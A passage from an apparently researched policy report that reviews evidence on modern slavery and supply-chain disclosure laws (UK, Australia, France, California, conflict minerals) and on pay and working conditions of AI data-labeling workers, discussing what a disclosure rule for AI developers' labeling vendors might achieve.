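Nearly half of the updated statements ran to more than 1,000 words, up from 36 percent, but Ergon found no appreciable change in quality. Most also failed to cover contractors such as caterers and security guards, because companies thought of slavery as a problem of the goods they bought and the people they employed directly. Data labeling could easily be left out for the same reason, since a labeling vendor supplies a service and the people doing the work are not the developer's staff.

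Young and Gad (2022), in *Modern Slavery Reporting Practices in the UK*, assessed 100 listed companies for the British accounting regulator. Twelve had no modern slavery statement. About a third of the statements were clear and easy to read, and the longest often contained boilerplate. Most companies reported that they assessed the risk of slavery, but only 28 percent of those disclosed a plan for dealing with the risks they had identified. A quarter published results against their own performance indicators, and 12 percent confirmed that they had based decisions on them. The companies' annual reports hardly mentioned modern slavery, and only 14 percent linked to the statement.

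More recent work finds the same weaknesses. *Beyond Compliance* (2025), by the anti-slavery group Walk Free, covers 70 British and 56 Australian statements from the year to June 2024. Only 41 percent of the companies described a whistleblowing channel open to workers in their supply chains. IEMA's *Just one in four global companies disclose finding modern slavery* (2025) reports on a benchmark of the 100 largest listed companies worldwide that do business in the UK. Twenty-three disclosed finding a case of modern slavery in the previous year, and only one reported that the victims were satisfied with what it had done for them.

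The trade association techUK (2026) warns of a visible gap between what technology companies claim in these statements and what they can prove. It cites the government's March 2025 guidance, which distinguishes good practice from best practice. For best practice, the guidance asks for evidence such as outcome measures and monitoring results, which Alder's statement would not include.

### Australia and Canada

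Australian companies' reports varied widely in the first year, even though the country's law prescribes the topics. Researchers at the Monash Centre for Financial Studies (2022) read the first statements of the 300 largest listed companies and found that some went well beyond the law while others barely met it. *Moving from paper to practice*, a study for ACSI, which represents Australian pension funds, gave the 200 largest an average of 15.4 points out of 41. Almost all addressed the required topics in some way, but only 31 scored 20 points or more.

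Campaigners judged the first statements more harshly in *Paper Promises*, which found little evidence of action in the areas most likely to help workers. A year later, its sequel, *Broken Promises*, reached the same conclusion. Reporting had improved somewhat, but mostly in what the sequel calls "paper-based" responses, such as new policies, supplier codes and staff training.

ACSI's *Compliance without ambition* (2023) looks more encouraging. By the third round of statements, the average score of the 200 largest companies had risen to 44 percent, eight points more than in 2021. About a third of companies had raised their own scores by half, many from a low base. The two accounts are compatible, because companies can earn points for the paperwork that the campaigners dismiss. Alder could raise its score from four to six by describing its code of conduct and training course in detail, without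 speaking to any labeling vendors.

Companies can also report in detail on some parts of their business while neglecting more important ones. Ahmed, Chapple and Christ examined 370 Australian statements from financial services companies, comparing their first ones in 2020 with those of 2023, and found that the companies paid limited attention to slavery risks in the financial value chain. A bank can describe its uniform and cleaning suppliers at length and leave out the businesses it lends to. An AI developer could similarly describe its chip and catering suppliers and leave out its data labelers.

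Canada's first reports were not due until 2024, so there is much less research on them. In *AIMSCheck*, Bora, Arodi and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Australian statements to check for compliance, then tested them on British and Canadian ones. The models also performed well on these, which suggests that companies in all three countries write about the subject in similar ways. The study offers little evidence on whether Canada's fines have made reports there more specific.

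### Whether stricter laws produce more specific text

French companies that also operate in Britain have to report under both kinds of law, which makes them unusually useful for comparison. In *Corporate Responses to Tackling Modern Slavery*, McGaughey, Voss and Cullen (2022) compared 16 French vigilance plans with 43 British statements from nine manufacturers headquartered in France. They meant the comparison partly as a forecast for Australia, where these companies had not yet reported.

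| What the document covers | French plans (16) | British statements (43) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk mapping or assessment | 15 (94%) | 13 (30%) |
| Who is responsible in the company | 14 (88%) | 19 (44%) |
| Performance indicators | 12 (75%) | 10 (23%) |
| Results | 8 (50%) | 10 (23%) |
| Self-evaluation audits | 7 (44%) | 5 (12%) |
| Third-party audits | 6 (38%) | 2 (5%) |

The same companies wrote both sets of documents, so differences in size, industry or corporate culture can't explain much of the gap. Legrand, which makes electrical equipment, discussed its audits in some detail in its French plans but left them out of its British statements. It evidently had the information and published it where the law was more demanding.

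The sample is small, however, and McGaughey and colleagues do not claim that it is representative. Some of the British statements date from before the French law took effect. French plans also cover the environment, so a company may have mapped a risk of pollution rather than forced labor. Even under the stricter law, companies rarely reported far down the supply chain. Only four of the documents specified how many tiers of suppliers the company had assessed. For data labeling, the most important thing to ask suppliers is who their subcontractors are. Only one document, a British statement from the luxury group LVMH, recorded that the company required suppliers to disclose this when it selected them.

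The comparison also can't separate the effect of France's required topics from that of its legal liability. Walk Free's study helps a little, because it also scored 99 statements under the due diligence laws of Germany, France and Norway. Germany required companies to disclose incidents, and 58 percent reported worker exploitation, against 26 percent in France and 24 percent in Norway. On identifying risks, where Norway's rules were more detailed, Norwegian companies led with 78 percent, against 61 percent in Germany and 58 percent in France.

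In each case, companies did best on the point their own law spelled out. If fear of penalties were the main cause, German companies should have led on both points, though German enforcement was light anyway. The wording of the law therefore seems to matter a good deal by itself. But the groups were small (31 German, 31 French and 37 Norwegian companies), and Walk Free warns that the laws and reporting periods differ too much for a direct comparison.

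Companies can also answer a precise question vaguely. Those that disclosed incidents often filed them under headings such as "social standards" or "human resources" and said little about where the incidents happened or how the company resolved them. Nearly three quarters of those under the three due diligence laws mentioned a process for remedying harm, but only 11 percent of these described remedies centered on the affected workers, such as compensation. A developer could likewise report "three labor incidents at vendors" without saying whether raters had gone unpaid.

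Some of the difference between company reports under reporting laws and under due diligence laws comes from what the laws require companies to do besides report. Under the three due diligence laws, 78 percent of companies described a whistleblowing channel for supply-chain workers, almost twice the share under the British and Australian acts. When a law requires companies to set up such a channel, they have one to describe.

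Companies can easily ignore required topics when there is no penalty. Among the earliest Australian statements, McGaughey and colleagues found one from the software company Infor that covered both Britain and Australia. It seemed to follow Britain's list of optional topics more closely than Australia's compulsory list, and it also skipped one of the British topics. Penalties may have more effect on whether companies publish a statement at all. Two in five of the companies covered by Britain's act did not publish one, and according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the government had never gone to court to make a company publish.

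### Learning and imitation

Companies get better at the formalities. The share of British statements that met the minimum requirements was about 9 percent in 2016, 19 percent in 2018 and 30 percent in 2020, though the tests differed slightly. The share of statements without a clear sign-off fell from 21 to 6 percent between Ergon Associates' two samples.

Improvement in substance is harder to find. Young and Gad found somewhat more information than an earlier study of the FTSE 100 had, even though their sample included smaller companies, which tend to disclose less. Ergon followed the same companies over time and found that their text got longer but its quality stayed the same. Its interviews suggest that one reason is waning interest among company leaders. A manager at the retailer John Lewis said it had been easier to interest the board when the act was new, and another company said that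 reporting alone could not sustain its leaders' attention.

Companies may need more time to learn how to report than these studies allowed. Birkey and colleagues cite research on an older French law on social and environmental reporting that found companies reported more, and reported better, in 2010 than in 2004. But they also cite research that found substantive information remained very limited under French rules.

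Companies also learn from one another. In 2016 Phil Bloomer, who ran the nonprofit that collected the British statements, pointed out that many were similar enough to suggest shared templates. *Modern Slavery in Supply Chains*, a study of 101 clothing and textile firms, found five broad types of disclosure and much variety, but predicted that the firms' responses would become more uniform. In Australia, ACSI described a "race to the middle", in which most companies tried to satisfy the law without disclosing more than their main competitors did.

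Imitation can also raise standards. McGaughey and colleagues found whistleblowing channels in 26 of the British statements, although only the French law requires them. The companies may have carried the practice over from France, or they may have followed British government guidance, which also mentions such channels. There are few large AI developers, and each follows the others closely. If the first to report named their labeling vendors, any that didn't would stand out, but if the first wrote like Alder, the rest could safely copy them.

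### Text and conduct

All these studies measure what companies write, which may be less than what they do. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre accepts that a statement may not reflect everything a company does. John Lewis deliberately shortened its 2017/18 report to avoid repetition, which a researcher scoring the report could mistake for a loss of interest. Companies also have reason to keep quiet about good work. A developer that inspects its vendors and finds unpaid raters must decide whether to publish a fact that journalists will quote against it, a decision it would not face if it had never looked. Of the 100 global companies in the 2025 benchmark, the 23 that disclosed a case of modern slavery may well have searched hardest.

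A company can also claim to do more than it does. The coders check a statement against a list of topics but don't visit suppliers or interview workers, so a policy against withholding pay earns its points whether or not anyone enforces it. Birch's statement would get eight points out of twelve from a careful reader, even though the inspectors, the firm in Nairobi and the 31 raters don't exist.

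## What reporting laws have changed for workers and suppliers

Researchers can't tell whether a reporting law helped anyone without records that the reporting companies did not write. Economists and accounting scholars have used supplier ratings, factory inspections, injury records and databases of armed attacks. None of their studies covers data labeling, and few measure forced labor, because employers hide it. But the studies can show whether disclosure by companies at one end of a supply chain changes conditions at the other, which ratings of the companies' statements can't.

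### Separating a law from everything else

Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a new law makes large AI developers report on their labeling vendors, and a researcher counts the vendors that pay their raters late.

| Vendors paying late, out of every 100 | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling to covered developers | 40 | 25 | −15 |
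| Selling only to developers too small for the law | 38 | 33 | −5 |

Late payment fell by 15 points among vendors covered by the law. It also fell by 5 points where the law did not apply, perhaps because vendors bought better payroll software. The covered vendors would probably have improved by about 5 points without the law, so its estimated effect is the difference, a 10-point fall.

This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed equally without the law. If reporters exposed late payment at the largest developers' vendors that same year, researchers would mistake the effect of the reporting for an effect of the law. They therefore check whether the two groups were changing at the same rate before the law, although that can't rule out a later event that affected only one group.

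### Suppliers under the California act

The best evidence that a law that only requires reporting can change conduct comes from the same California act that produced so much vague text. In a 2022 study in *The Accounting Review*, Guoman She, an accounting scholar at the University of Hong Kong, examined what covered companies and their suppliers did after the act. Suppliers' human rights performance improved by 15 percent and their labor-law violations declined, according to *Power to the Stakeholders*, HKU Business School's summary of her research. Companies also checked their suppliers more, though the act doesn't require them to. Some dropped suppliers with bad records, and some started buying from suppliers with good ones.

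*Mandatory nonfinancial disclosure increases supply chain transparency*, a Boston College research brief that appears to describe the same study, reports a sample of 1,500 companies between 2005 and 2016.

The effects were stronger for companies that campaign groups were monitoring, those with more socially minded investors, and those whose suppliers worked in countries with a high risk of abuse. She attributes this to companies acting early because they expected someone to read their disclosures and embarrass them. The pattern fits that explanation, although campaigners may also have pressed the same companies harder in those years for other reasons.

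A 15 percent improvement in suppliers' performance does not mean that 15 percent fewer workers suffered abuse, because part of it may come from switching suppliers. If a developer buys from three vendors that score 20, 60 and 70, their average is 50. Dropping the worst one raises the average to 65, but no rater is better off, and the raters at the dropped vendor may lose their jobs. A study like this can include only suppliers that someone has identified and assessed, which probably leaves out small subcontractors.

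The comparison also has a weakness, because companies outside the act necessarily differ from covered ones in size, industry or place of business. In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, many of whom made clothes for Western retailers. This put particular pressure on clothing companies, whether or not they had to report in California.

Birkey and colleagues found that the first statements under the act were mostly symbolic, which is compatible with She's result. Having to publish a statement can lead a company to check its suppliers more closely, even if the company follows its lawyers' advice to keep the statement vague.

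Other research supports the idea that buyers can discipline suppliers. *ESG Shocks in Global Supply Chains*, a preliminary paper by Bisetti, She and Žaldokas, found that American companies cut imports from a foreign supplier by 11.1 percent after the supplier had an environmental or social scandal. Where the cuts were larger, the supplier's ratings later rose more, and trade eventually resumed. *Does Compliance Pay?*, by Distelhorst and Locke, used data on more than 2,000 manufacturing establishments and found that retailers rewarded exporters that complied with social standards. In both studies, buyers responded to facts about particular suppliers, which a general statement doesn't provide.

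Two other papers suggest that companies may respond to reporting rules by shifting problems to less visible parts of their supply chains. *Migration of Global Supply Chains* examines rules in different countries that made companies report on environmental and social matters. The rules were correlated with more new suppliers in countries where enforcement was weaker and public information scarcer, though a supplier in such a country does not necessarily treat its workers worse. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* (2024) examines a British rule that made companies report emissions from their own activities and purchased energy, but not from other goods and services they bought. Covered companies' reported emissions fell, while the estimated emissions of their supply chains rose.

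The California act specifically covers suppliers, which may be why She found improvement where these papers found evasion. A rule that made AI developers report only on their direct vendors would be closer to the carbon rule and would give developers a reason to shift more work to subcontractors.

### The conflict minerals rule

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform the US Congress passed in 2010, covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and its neighbors. Armed groups in eastern Congo tax the miners and traders. Congress hoped that public reports from companies would reduce this income and push the groups to stop fighting. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted the detailed rule in 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014.

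Congress also told its auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to examine whether the rule promoted peace. *Conflict Minerals* (2024) is the last of GAO's 18 reports on the subject.

A phone maker buys capacitors from a component maker, which buys tantalum from a smelter, which buys ore from traders, who buy it from miners with hand tools. Under the rule, the phone maker starts with a "reasonable" inquiry into the minerals' country of origin. If it has reason to believe that the minerals came from the region and were not scrap, it must investigate further and file a fuller report.

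GAO read a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 reports that companies filed in 2023, the tenth year of reporting. It estimated that 63 percent of companies reached a preliminary conclusion about where their minerals came from. Of those that then investigated further, 62 percent could not determine the source.

GAO had earlier described smelters and refiners as "choke points" in these supply chains. The SEC lets a company rely on an industry group's audit of a smelter instead of tracing the ore back to the mine. A labeling vendor is in a similar position because it combines the work of many raters into one file. But labels should be easier to trace than metal, because the file can identify each rater by number, while smelting mixes ore from different mines.

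A court ruling weakened the rule in its first year of reporting. The SEC had required companies to identify products "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In April 2014 a federal appeals court held that forcing companies to publish this description violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. SEC staff then told companies that they did not have to classify their products, and needed an outside audit only if they chose to call a product conflict free.

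In 2017 the staff went further, saying they would not recommend action against companies that left out the description of their due diligence. That guidance does not bind the commission, but Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), a law firm's notice to companies, confirms that partial relief still applied to this year's reports. The rule thus lost both the simple description that customers could have compared and much of its outside checking.

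GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. It compared territories that the rule was likely to affect most with territories that it was likely to affect less, from July 2004 to December 2022, and controlled for mineral prices, rainfall, past violence and violence nearby. It also found that violence had spread to affected territories with small-scale gold mines. In an average territory of this kind, the estimated chance of a violent event in any month rose by 43 to 95 percent from its level before the act.

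The likely reason is that the rule is easier to avoid with gold. Most Congolese gold goes to jewelry markets in the Middle East and Asia, which the rule doesn't cover, and gold is hard to trace once melted. Armed groups that found it harder to profit from tin or tantalum had reason to fight over gold instead.

The academic studies that GAO reviewed broadly agree about gold but not about tin, tantalum and tungsten. Parker and Vadheim found in 2017 that the act increased looting and violence against civilians in the short term. Bloem found in 2023 that the probability of conflict roughly doubled through 2016. But Baik and colleagues found in 2024 that once companies started reporting, conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, and more likely in those with an average number of gold mines. GAO's own analysis generally did not show a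 decline in conflict around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, though American diplomats reported in 2017 that armed groups had a smaller presence there than before.

Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Parker and Vadheim studied the years before 2013, when no company had yet filed a report, so they could only have measured what companies and governments did in anticipation. That included a ban on mining that Congo's president imposed in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. Baik and colleagues measured what happened after companies began reporting.

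GAO's estimate also can't fully separate the effect of the American rule from that of the Congolese ban, because it dates the rule's effect from July 2010, when the act became law, and uses the ban to help define which territories the rule affected most. The fighting also had other causes. M23, a rebel group that Rwanda's army supports, has fought in North Kivu, one of the three provinces, and a rebellion there could be mistaken for an effect of the rule. The SEC objected to parts of GAO's method, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change its findings.

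There is good evidence that the rule did not bring peace, and weaker evidence that it caused more violence. Experts told GAO they would not have expected the rule alone to reduce violence much, because armed groups have other income. For example, M23 was making about $27,000 a month at one border crossing by taxing pedestrians who carried goods.

Bloem found that the number of workers at the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines in his data fell by 42 to 51 percent. He suggests that some miners who lost their income joined armed groups, which could help explain the violence.

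In June 2026 leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked the president to end, revise or waive the rule. They quoted a Rwandan minister who had told Congress that it produced an "Africa-free" rather than a "conflict-free" market, because companies avoided the region. They also cited a Washington Post report that the rule had pushed millions of miners and their families deeper into poverty, and an estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance.

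Their letter is advocacy, and it quotes GAO selectively. It repeats the finding on violence but omits that industry representatives and experts told GAO the rule had made companies learn more about their supply chains and track minerals better. A bill to repeal the requirement reached the House calendar in March 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

If a disclosure rule required an AI developer to name its vendors in Kenya, where reporters have found poor working conditions, the developer might move the work elsewhere, as the mineral buyers did. Its next report would look better, but raters in Nairobi would lose work.

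### Facts from inspectors

The next section of the Dodd-Frank Act, Section 1503, had a better result. It required mine owners that report to the SEC to include each mine's safety violations in their financial reports. American mine inspectors already published these violations online, so the law made almost nothing new public. This let Christensen and colleagues (2017) test whether it matters where public information appears.

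One study compared mines whose owners were covered by a reporting law with mines whose owners were not. Safety citations and injuries fell at the covered mines relative to the others. Labor productivity also fell slightly, which suggests that owners improved safety by spending more time on it. The two groups of mines differ in other ways, such as size. Mines report their own injuries, but inspectors write the citations, so better record-keeping by the owners can't explain the whole change.

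Investors and senior managers who would never search a government database read financial reports. Information about a labeling vendor might therefore have more effect in a developer's annual report than on a page about the company's values.

Clothing factories also provide good evidence. Better Work, a program of the UN's International Labour Organization, sends two assessors to a factory for two days to check documents and interview workers and managers. Since 2016 it has published the violations it finds at named factories, first in Jordan and Vietnam and later in Indonesia, Haiti and Nicaragua. In *Public Disclosure of Supplier Labor Standards*, Li, Kuruvilla and colleagues (2025) used 5,330 assessments from 2015 to early 2020 to compare factories in these five countries with factories in Bangladesh and Cambodia.

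Compliance with 24 published standards, such as paying for overtime and keeping emergency exits unlocked, improved by 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points more in the five countries, depending on the statistical method. That is less than one additional standard per factory, but average compliance was already about 90 percent, which left limited room to improve. Compliance with standards that Better Work checked but did not publish improved by about as much, so most factories did not neglect unpublished problems to fix published ones. Factories that had already attracted bad press were a partial exception. They improved faster on the published standards but more slowly on unrelated unpublished ones.

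The comparison group also had some disclosure. Cambodia had its own website listing factory violations, and a separate program published safety inspections in Bangladesh. Both would tend to make the estimated effect too small. When Li and colleagues counted Cambodia and Haiti as disclosing throughout, the estimate grew. But Better Work is a program, not a reporting law, and it also advises factories, so publication alone might achieve less elsewhere.

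Li and colleagues also tested whether factories did better when their main buyer was more open about its own policies and suppliers, and found no significant effect. Their measure was rough because they knew the buyers' names for only one year and gave a zero to any buyer missing from the data or from the transparency index they used. Those zeros made up 58 percent of the observations. Still, the result raises doubts about laws on the British model, which require a statement from the buyer but no facts about any particular workplace.

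The separate program in Bangladesh was the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, a legally binding agreement that clothing brands and trade unions signed in 2013 after the Rana Plaza collapse. Independent engineers inspected the factories, and the Accord published each factory's results and repair progress. Brands had to make sure that factories could afford the repairs, and to stop buying from any that refused to make them. Unions could take a brand to arbitration. They did so against two brands, and both settled.

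Factories under the Accord corrected most of the hazards that the first inspections found. There is no equally good comparison group for the Accord, because it covered so many of the country's export factories, and other programs and the government were also inspecting buildings. The Accord also combined publication with engineers, money and enforceable promises, so its success is weak evidence for the effect of publication alone. A data-labeling version would be a contract in which developers promised raters' unions that they would pay for better conditions.

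### Interviews and official reviews

No study comparable to She's has measured the British act's effects on workers. The evidence on its effects is mainly the opinions of informed people. *Modern Slavery Disclosure Regulation and Global Supply Chains* (Islam and Van Staden, 2021) reports on 14 interviews from September 2018 to February 2019. Seven were with anti-slavery campaign groups, three with corporate and industry managers, two with ethical investment firms, and one each with a government representative and an adviser to an accounting body.

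The campaigners doubted that the act would help eliminate slavery. One thought that companies mistook its purpose for reducing their own business risk, rather than reducing slavery and compensating victims. Campaigners also objected that the minimal requirements let managers disclose whatever suited them, and that the turnover threshold was arbitrary. Managers and officials were more positive and spoke of a "level playing field" for companies.

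These interviews help explain why a law might fail, but they don't measure how often laws fail. Campaign groups had lobbied for the reporting section, so they had reason to be disappointed by a weak version of it. Islam and Van Staden did not interview workers in supply chains, and the act was less than four years old at the time.

While considering a law of its own, the New Zealand government commissioned a review of the international evidence. *Modern Slavery Legislation* (2021), published by the country's business ministry, MBIE, concludes that most evaluations of European laws were not good enough to show whether the laws worked. Nobody has a reliable count of people in modern slavery, so governments tend to measure outputs, such as the number of company statements, instead of changes in workers' lives. The reviewers considered transparency necessary but unlikely to move companies beyond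 minimal compliance. They wrote that penalties "seem to work", although businesses generally oppose them. They considered it too early to judge due diligence laws.

In 2023, Australia's official review, led by the former regulator John McMillan, similarly found no hard evidence that the first years of the Australian act had meaningfully changed the lives of people in modern slavery. McMillan recommended penalizing companies that fail to report and requiring companies to have a due diligence system. In December 2024, the government accepted most of the recommendations, at least in principle, and promised to consult on penalties.

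A House of Lords committee examined the British act in 2024 and concluded that Britain had fallen behind countries with stronger laws. It called for compulsory due diligence and for sanctions on companies that don't comply. The government replied that it would consider how to strengthen the law, and in March 2025 it published the fuller guidance, which companies don't have to follow. In July 2025 Parliament's human rights committee also asked for a due diligence law, along with a ban on importing goods made with forced labor.

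The official reviewers had wider access to evidence than Islam and Van Staden, but they too relied largely on submissions and testimony. They found that nobody had collected the data needed to tell whether the acts had helped workers. To learn whether a data-labeling law works, a legislature would have to start recording raters' pay and complaints before the law took effect.

### Features that go with change

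The cases differ in what companies had to publish, who gathered the facts, who could act on them and what happened to companies that ignored the rules.

| Case | Specific facts? | Independent source? | Audience with leverage | Penalty | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California act | Few | No | Investors, campaigners | Court order; no fine | Better supplier performance |
| Conflict minerals rule | Some; origin often unknown | Rarely | Corporate buyers | Weakly enforced | Less violence: none found; more near gold mines |
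| Mine-safety reports | Yes | Government inspectors | Investors, managers | Fines under separate safety law | Fewer citations and injuries |
| Better Work website | Yes, for each factory | Outside assessors | Buyers, reporters | None attached to publication | Small gains in compliance |
| Bangladesh Accord | Yes, for each factory | Outside engineers | Brands, unions | Loss of customers; arbitration | Most hazards corrected; no clean comparison |
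| British act | Few | No | Few readers | Court order, never used | None shown |

In all three cases where an outsider gathered specific facts about identifiable workplaces, conditions there improved. Specific facts and independent sources always occur together in these cases, so we can't tell which matters more. Six cases from different industries can show only a correlation, even though several of the individual studies support a causal claim.

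California's law is the exception, because suppliers seem to have improved under it even though it didn't require specific facts or outside inspections, or impose fines. Outside scrutiny may explain this, since the effect was strongest where campaigners and investors were already watching. Few data-labeling vendors get that kind of attention. Guoman She's result therefore gives more reason to expect disclosure to work for the largest developers than for a small one whose vendors no reporter has visited.

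The evidence on penalties is the hardest to interpret. The Accord had the strongest sanctions, but it also had the most inspectors and money. Better Work's website had no penalty of its own and still produced gains, though a factory with a bad record risked losing customers. For a labeling vendor that depends on one developer for much of its revenue, as some in Silva's study did, losing that developer could be worse than a fine.

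## What is known about conditions in AI data labeling

Most of the public evidence on data workers' pay and conditions comes from unions, academics, campaign groups and reporters. Labeling vendors don't publish lists of their workers, so researchers find people through unions, appeals on social media or the vendor itself. Each route reaches different people. A union is likely to hear more from workers with a complaint, while workers may ignore an invitation forwarded by a manager they fear.

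### Surveys and interviews

The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by the Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 U.S. data workers and interviewed 15. Median pay was $15 an hour, and the median week had 29 paid hours. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and only 23 percent had health insurance from their employer.

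Two thirds of respondents also waited at least three hours a week for tasks to appear, and only 30 percent said they were paid when there were none. A worker with the median rate and hours makes $435 a week. If she also waits eight hours without pay, she averages $11.76 an hour. The study's annual earnings figure of $22,620 assumes 52 full weeks of work, although respondents described losing access to work as a problem.

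Of the workers who took part, 86 percent worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and 87 percent said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for, which could affect the quality of their labels as well as their working day. The Alphabet Workers Union campaigns for these workers, so people with grievances were probably more likely to take part, and applying these percentages to all American data workers is risky.

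The labeling vendor Scale AI has also sponsored research. *AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (Combs, 2025) describes a report that the consultancy Oxford Economics compiled for the company, in which many annotators called the job a stepping stone to professional growth. The union's respondents often saw no chance of advancement. Each result suited its sponsor, but both groups may have answered truthfully, since a student labeling between semesters would judge the job differently from a parent who depends on the income.

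*Ghost Workers*, by two American groups, concluded that conditions in the United States resemble those in the global South. Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin that scores companies on how they treat workers, found a large difference. According to Silva, its international survey of crowdworkers showed substantially worse conditions in the South, even for workers there who did the same tasks for the same client and performed as well or better. Differences in skill are therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap.

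The disagreement is partly about what to compare. Insecurity, unpaid time and poor training appear in both places, but pay differs widely. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) cites a Time magazine investigation that found Sama's Kenyan employees earned under $2 an hour for labeling violent and abusive text to help make ChatGPT safer. Living costs are lower in Nairobi than in Ohio, but not low enough for workers to live comfortably on that pay.

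Many later accounts of low pay in Kenya rely on that one investigation, so they don't independently confirm it. Regional overviews require similar caution. GIZ's *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026) covers South Asia, Southeast Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa, and attributes the growth of outsourced data work there to scarce jobs, high youth unemployment and weak regulation. GIZ's companion volume, *Engineered precarities* (2026), explains that the series draws on existing research and consultations with people including labor organizers, researchers, policy specialists and people involved in media investigations. Those consulted were well placed to identify problems, but couldn't establish how common they are.

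Interviews are better at explaining why people accept the work. For *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (2026), Posada set out to study data workers across Latin America during the pandemic. Most of those he encountered were in Venezuela, a country in economic crisis, which itself suggests a reason they took the work. He interviewed 38 workers and analyzed web traffic and labeling instructions. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 workers in six countries, including Kenya, Syria and Brazil, researched their own workplaces by talking to colleagues. Colleagues may tell them things they would hide from a professor, but the 19 choose their own questions, so the workplaces are hard to compare.

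Workers' accounts point to serious health risks in data work, but they don't establish what share of data workers becomes ill. The best-known cases concern content moderators, who review what users post on social media. Former moderators have sued Sama and Meta over harm they say the work caused. Data workers who label abusive text for safety training see similar material. Ordinary labeling can also be a strain. In 2023, after Sama had stopped doing content moderation, its workers told Fairwork about long hours, high job strain and a risk of burnout. An image annotator said in a later interview that by the end of a shift "your brain has been locked in a tiny container".

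### Mapping the vendors

Silva traced which vendors the large technology companies use. She relied on public sources, so a vendor could get onto her list of 30 because a reporter investigated it, a union organized there or the vendor advertised a famous client. A vendor could easily be missing if neither it nor its workers spoke publicly.

The list therefore doesn't show that Amazon, with 18 known vendors, outsources more labeling than Google, with 15. More of Amazon's suppliers may have become known, and a single vendor can have 50 workers or half a million. Some of the links are also uncertain. Scale AI, for example, did not confirm a relationship with Amazon when Silva asked. Crunchbase, a business database, lists almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI, so the 30 may be a small part of the industry.

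Fairwork had assessed only four of the 30, and all four scored below 5 out of 10. Two guaranteed the minimum wage, none guaranteed a living wage, and one protected workers' freedom to organize. Appen replied that it had since introduced rates at or above the local minimum wage. Scale AI called parts of Fairwork's method too subjective and said it also had safeguards to keep earnings at or above local minimums. Yet in 2025, workers in the Philippines who labeled data through Scale AI for Google's self-driving cars reported earning less than the legal minimum.

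The mapping also showed that Amazon, one of the largest buyers, already vets vendors. Its cloud marketplace recommends labeling companies to customers after checking their cybersecurity and whether their employees sign confidentiality agreements. Silva found no indication that it checks pay or working conditions.

### Contracts obtained through European data law

Interviews depend on what workers remember and dare to repeat. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) sought documents instead. They helped five workers request their files from two outsourcing companies. Three workers in Kenya had worked for Teleperformance and two in Nigeria for Sama, mostly as content moderators. The companies had never given the workers copies of their contracts or confidentiality agreements.

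The workers used Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It lets a person demand a copy of the personal data an organization holds about her, and the organization normally has a month to respond. The researchers argued that an employment contract is personal data. They also argued that the law covered these employers, even though the workers were in Africa, because Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris and Sama has offices in the Netherlands.

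Each worker first asked the company to confirm that it held data about them, then listed the documents they wanted, and then sent up to three reminders. The process lasted from November 2024 to March 2025. Both companies first replied that Kenyan law applied, not European law. Teleperformance made the workers use an online form that offered only preset choices, and once sent a broken link. It also directed them to a website that stored payslips, but two no longer had their passwords and the third couldn't download anything.

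Three workers eventually received contracts, and a fourth received an appointment letter. The two at Sama also received their confidentiality agreements, though one copy was initially missing the page with clauses 4 to 11.

The documents showed several things that interviews alone could not have proved:

- Teleperformance had hired one content moderator as a "Swahili customer representative". A document describing a Sama moderator's duties never used the words "content moderation" and did not mention traumatic material.
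- Teleperformance's contracts set working weeks of 45 to 48 hours and let managers require more. Sama's required work beyond normal hours without extra pay.
- Sama renewed one worker's contract for a single week.
- Bonuses could reach 20 percent of monthly pay at both companies, but depended on targets that the contracts did not state.

Teleperformance paid 30,000 to 36,000 Kenyan shillings a month, or roughly $230 to $280. Sama paid 40,000 shillings plus an allowance of 20,000 a month.

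Sama's confidentiality agreements covered information about employees and the company's operations, which could include a worker's own hours and tasks. The agreements lasted five years after the job ended, and the company could seek a court order against anyone who broke them. If a developer responded to a disclosure law by publishing a flattering account of conditions at its vendor, the people best able to contradict it might be afraid to do so.

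Tighanimine and colleagues present their study as a proof of concept. Its five participants had already spoken publicly about their jobs and do not represent the whole workforce. But contracts are usually standard forms, so an unusual clause in one is likely to appear in many others. The companies' partial replies do not amount to a legal ruling that the GDPR covers African workers. The researchers had professional legal help and doubt that workers acting alone would have overcome the obstacles.

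The same right of access is at issue in complaints against Scale AI. On October 27, 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria about Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelance data workers. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb accuses the company of tracking people invasively while they work and forcing them to undergo biometric identity checks to earn money. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, also reports allegations that the trackers passed data to TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, and that Scale AI did not answer workers' requests for their own data.

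Scale AI called the claims unfounded and said that Outlier discloses its practices and obtains contributors' consent. No regulator had ruled on the complaints when Rijo wrote.

Even noyb, a well-prepared complainant, had trouble establishing who Scale AI's customers were. It listed Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Anthropic and the US government in its announcement, but according to Rijo, the complaints cite only the first three. Google announced in 2025 that it would cut ties with Scale AI, so its inclusion in the announcement may be out of date.

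### Two vendors before and after an assessment

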